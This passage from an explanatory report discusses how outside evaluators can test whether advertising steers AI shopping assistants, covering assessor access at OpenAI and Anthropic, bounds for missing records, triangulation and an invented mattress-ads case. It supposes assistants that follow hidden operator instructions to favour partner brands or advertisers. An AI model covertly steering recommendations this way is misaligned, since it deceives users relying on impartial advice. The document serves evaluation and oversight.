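OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff where an evaluation needs them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.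 OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right given these terms.

Of the announced projects, Transluce's comes closest to addressing commercial influence, but none examines ads or product recommendations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. An assessor with training data and source code could in principle check whether OpenAI rewards its models for recommending products, which no replay can do, but only if the agreed scope included that question.

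Deep access can also produce findings that nobody else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details could have helped others to speed up too. A company could make a similar case for withholding its ad-ranking formula. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on what was redacted.

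American authorities may be able to compel more disclosure, because investigations and lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and California sued OpenAI in November. But California's case, as ITPro describes it, is about loss of control over AI systems, and records from either proceeding may stay confidential.

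Sellers may have a more practical way to test whether advertising affects unpaid mentions. OpenAI launched a Business Hub in November. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, it gives verified businesses data on how their websites appear in ChatGPT, including mentions and clicks. A group of shops could pool this data and draw lots each week to decide which of them advertise. If a shop's unpaid mentions rose in the weeks it advertised, that would be some evidence of influence, though the ads might also prompt users to ask about the shop by name.

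### Giving a range when records are missing

An evaluator often gets only some of the records. Suppose she wants to know how often shopping assistants follow a hidden instruction to favour a partner. She has the system prompt for 60% of conversations, and 10% of those show the behaviour. For the other 40%, nobody recorded the prompt, so she can't tell whether the assistant was following such an instruction.

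If none of the missing conversations show the behaviour, the overall rate is $0.6 \times 10\% = 6\%$. If all of them do, it is $6\% + 40\% = 46\%$. In general, with a share $p$ of conversations on record and a rate $r$ among those, the overall rate $\theta$ satisfies

$$p\,r \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; p\,r + (1-p)$$

The economist Charles Manski developed the theory of such bounds, starting in the late 1980s. The earlier range for the share of ads that MCP server owners inserted comes from the same reasoning.

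Reporting only a rate of 10% assumes that the missing conversations resemble the others. That is doubtful, because an operator with something to hide has a reason not to keep its prompts. The range is as wide as the share of conversations that is missing, so collecting ten times as many conversations wouldn't narrow it. To narrow it, the evaluator needs further assumptions or some of the missing records.

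| What she adds | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6–46% |
| Assumes the behaviour is at least as common in the missing conversations | 10–46% |
| Assumes it is also at most three times as common there | 10–18% |
| Recovers the prompts for 200 missing conversations chosen at random, and finds the behaviour in 30 | About 10–14% |

Recovering 200 prompts gives the narrowest range and requires no assumption about why the others are missing. An evaluator negotiating for access should therefore prefer a small random sample of all the data to a large log with gaps.

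Missing records make the difference between two rates more uncertain than either rate alone. Suppose the recorded rate is 12% in conversations with ads and 10% in those without, and 40% of the prompts are missing from each group. The true rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 47.2% with ads and from 6% to 46% without. The difference could then be anywhere from −38.8 to +41.2 points, so an evaluator couldn't tell which group had the higher rate.

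### Methods that fail for different reasons

Averaging the results of several methods makes sense if they all estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. The methods in this field rarely meet either condition. For example, a laboratory test estimates how a model reacts to an ad in its input, while an audit estimates how answers differ between accounts.

Evaluators can learn more by combining methods with different sources of error and checking which explanations fit all the results. Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith described this approach, called triangulation, for medical research in 2016. They advise researchers to state each method's main bias and its likely direction. If one method tends to overstate an effect and another tends to understate it, the true effect probably lies between their results, apart from sampling error.

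### Do ads change the unpaid recommendations?

In this invented case, the price-comparison company starts showing ads below its assistant's answers, on the free plan only. It launches them in ten countries in March, ten in June and ten in September. OpenAI has introduced ads in a similar way.

The evaluator first defines the outcome as the share of answers to mattress questions that recommend a brand from a list of advertisers, which she draws up before the launch. The baseline is the same assistant without the advertising programme or anything the company introduced to support it.

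In the laboratory, she puts a mattress ad in the model's input and compares the answers with those it gives after an ad for an unrelated product. The share is 20% with the unrelated ad and 32% with the mattress ad. This shows that the model doesn't simply ignore ads, but it doesn't show that the live product ever puts one in the model's input.

She then audits the product with twin test accounts on both plans in the March countries. The product recommends an advertised brand in 27% of answers on the free plan and 22% on the paid plan, a difference of 5 points (±2). This is unlikely to be due to chance, and she measured it in the product people use. But the paid plan may run a different model, which could also explain the gap.

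To deal with that, she uses the staggered launch. She has asked the same questions on the free plan in all 30 countries every week since January. After ads begin in a country, the share rises 4 points (±2) more than in countries still waiting for them. Neither a constant difference between plans nor a new model that affects every country equally can produce this result. She uses only the March and June launches, because by September no country is still waiting. Countries that already have ads would make a poor comparison, since their answers may still be changing in response to the ads. Two explanations remain besides the ads. The company may have introduced something else on the same dates, or the advertisers may have timed publicity campaigns to match the launches, filling the web with new pages for the assistant to find.

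The company now opens its logs. They show no ad text in the model's input, which rules out the route she tested in the laboratory, but they do show that on each launch date the assistant began to search a product feed that the advertisers supply. The company replays 3,000 free-plan requests with and without that feed, keeping the retrieved web pages the same. In 205 pairs only the reply with the feed recommends an advertised brand, and in 100 only the reply without it does. The feed therefore raises the rate of advertised-brand recommendations by $(205 - 100)/3000$, or 3.5 percentage points (±1.1). The publicity campaigns can't explain this increase because any new web pages were in both versions.

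She could then write:

Between March and August, the advertising programme made the assistant about 4 percentage points (range 2 to 6) more likely to recommend advertised mattress brands on the free plan. A product feed from advertisers, introduced with the ads, raised the recommendation rate by about 3.5 points (2.4 to 4.6) in replayed conversations. The logged model inputs contain no ad text.

The evidence doesn't quite justify saying that the feed caused most of the rise. If the total was 6 points and the feed added 2.4, other causes were responsible for more than half. "Ads influence the answers" would also be a poor summary, because the company could truthfully reply that the model never receives the ads. The 12 points from the laboratory don't belong in the claim, since the product doesn't use that route.

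Without the logs and the replay, she could report only that recommendations shifted towards advertisers when the ads arrived, since the laboratory test alone shows only that this model is susceptible to ads in its input.

### When the methods share a mistake

The audit, the launch comparison and the replay all show an effect in the same direction, but they may share a fault because, for example, they all use the same grader. If the grader counts "the Larkfield is widely available" as a recommendation, and the feed makes such remarks more common, all three methods will show an effect even if the advice hasn't changed.

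Different methods could also miss the same steering. Camargo suggests that steering could make a system describe a preferred brand favourably or mention its rivals' drawbacks more often. A count of recommendations could overlook both, whichever method produced the answers.

Agreement between two methods is much weaker evidence if they share a fault. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If both use the same bad grader, and it accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, both will be wrong about 8% of the time, which is little better than using one method.

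The best reply to this objection is to list what each method assumes and try to break each assumption separately.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader makes the same mistakes with and without ads | All | Have people label 300 answers from each group without knowing which is which |
| Without ads, the rates in all countries would have moved together | Launch comparison | Repeat the analysis with false launch dates before March |
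| The replay behaves like the product | Replay | Replay requests with nothing changed and compare the rate with the recorded one |
| The logs are complete | Replay, and the finding about ad text | Send test conversations to the live product and look for them in the logs |
| Test accounts get the same answers as customers | Audit and launch comparison | Compare their answers with logged answers to similar questions |

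Two further checks test the whole analysis. The evaluator can run it on garden chair brands that don't advertise, where the effect should be close to zero. The company can also add a small bias of known size to a copy of the assistant, without telling her which brand it favours, to see whether her methods recover the bias.

Passing these checks makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule one out, because the list contains only the assumptions somebody thought of. The company has the strongest motive to find a gap in the list, so the evaluator should ask it for objections before either side sees the results.
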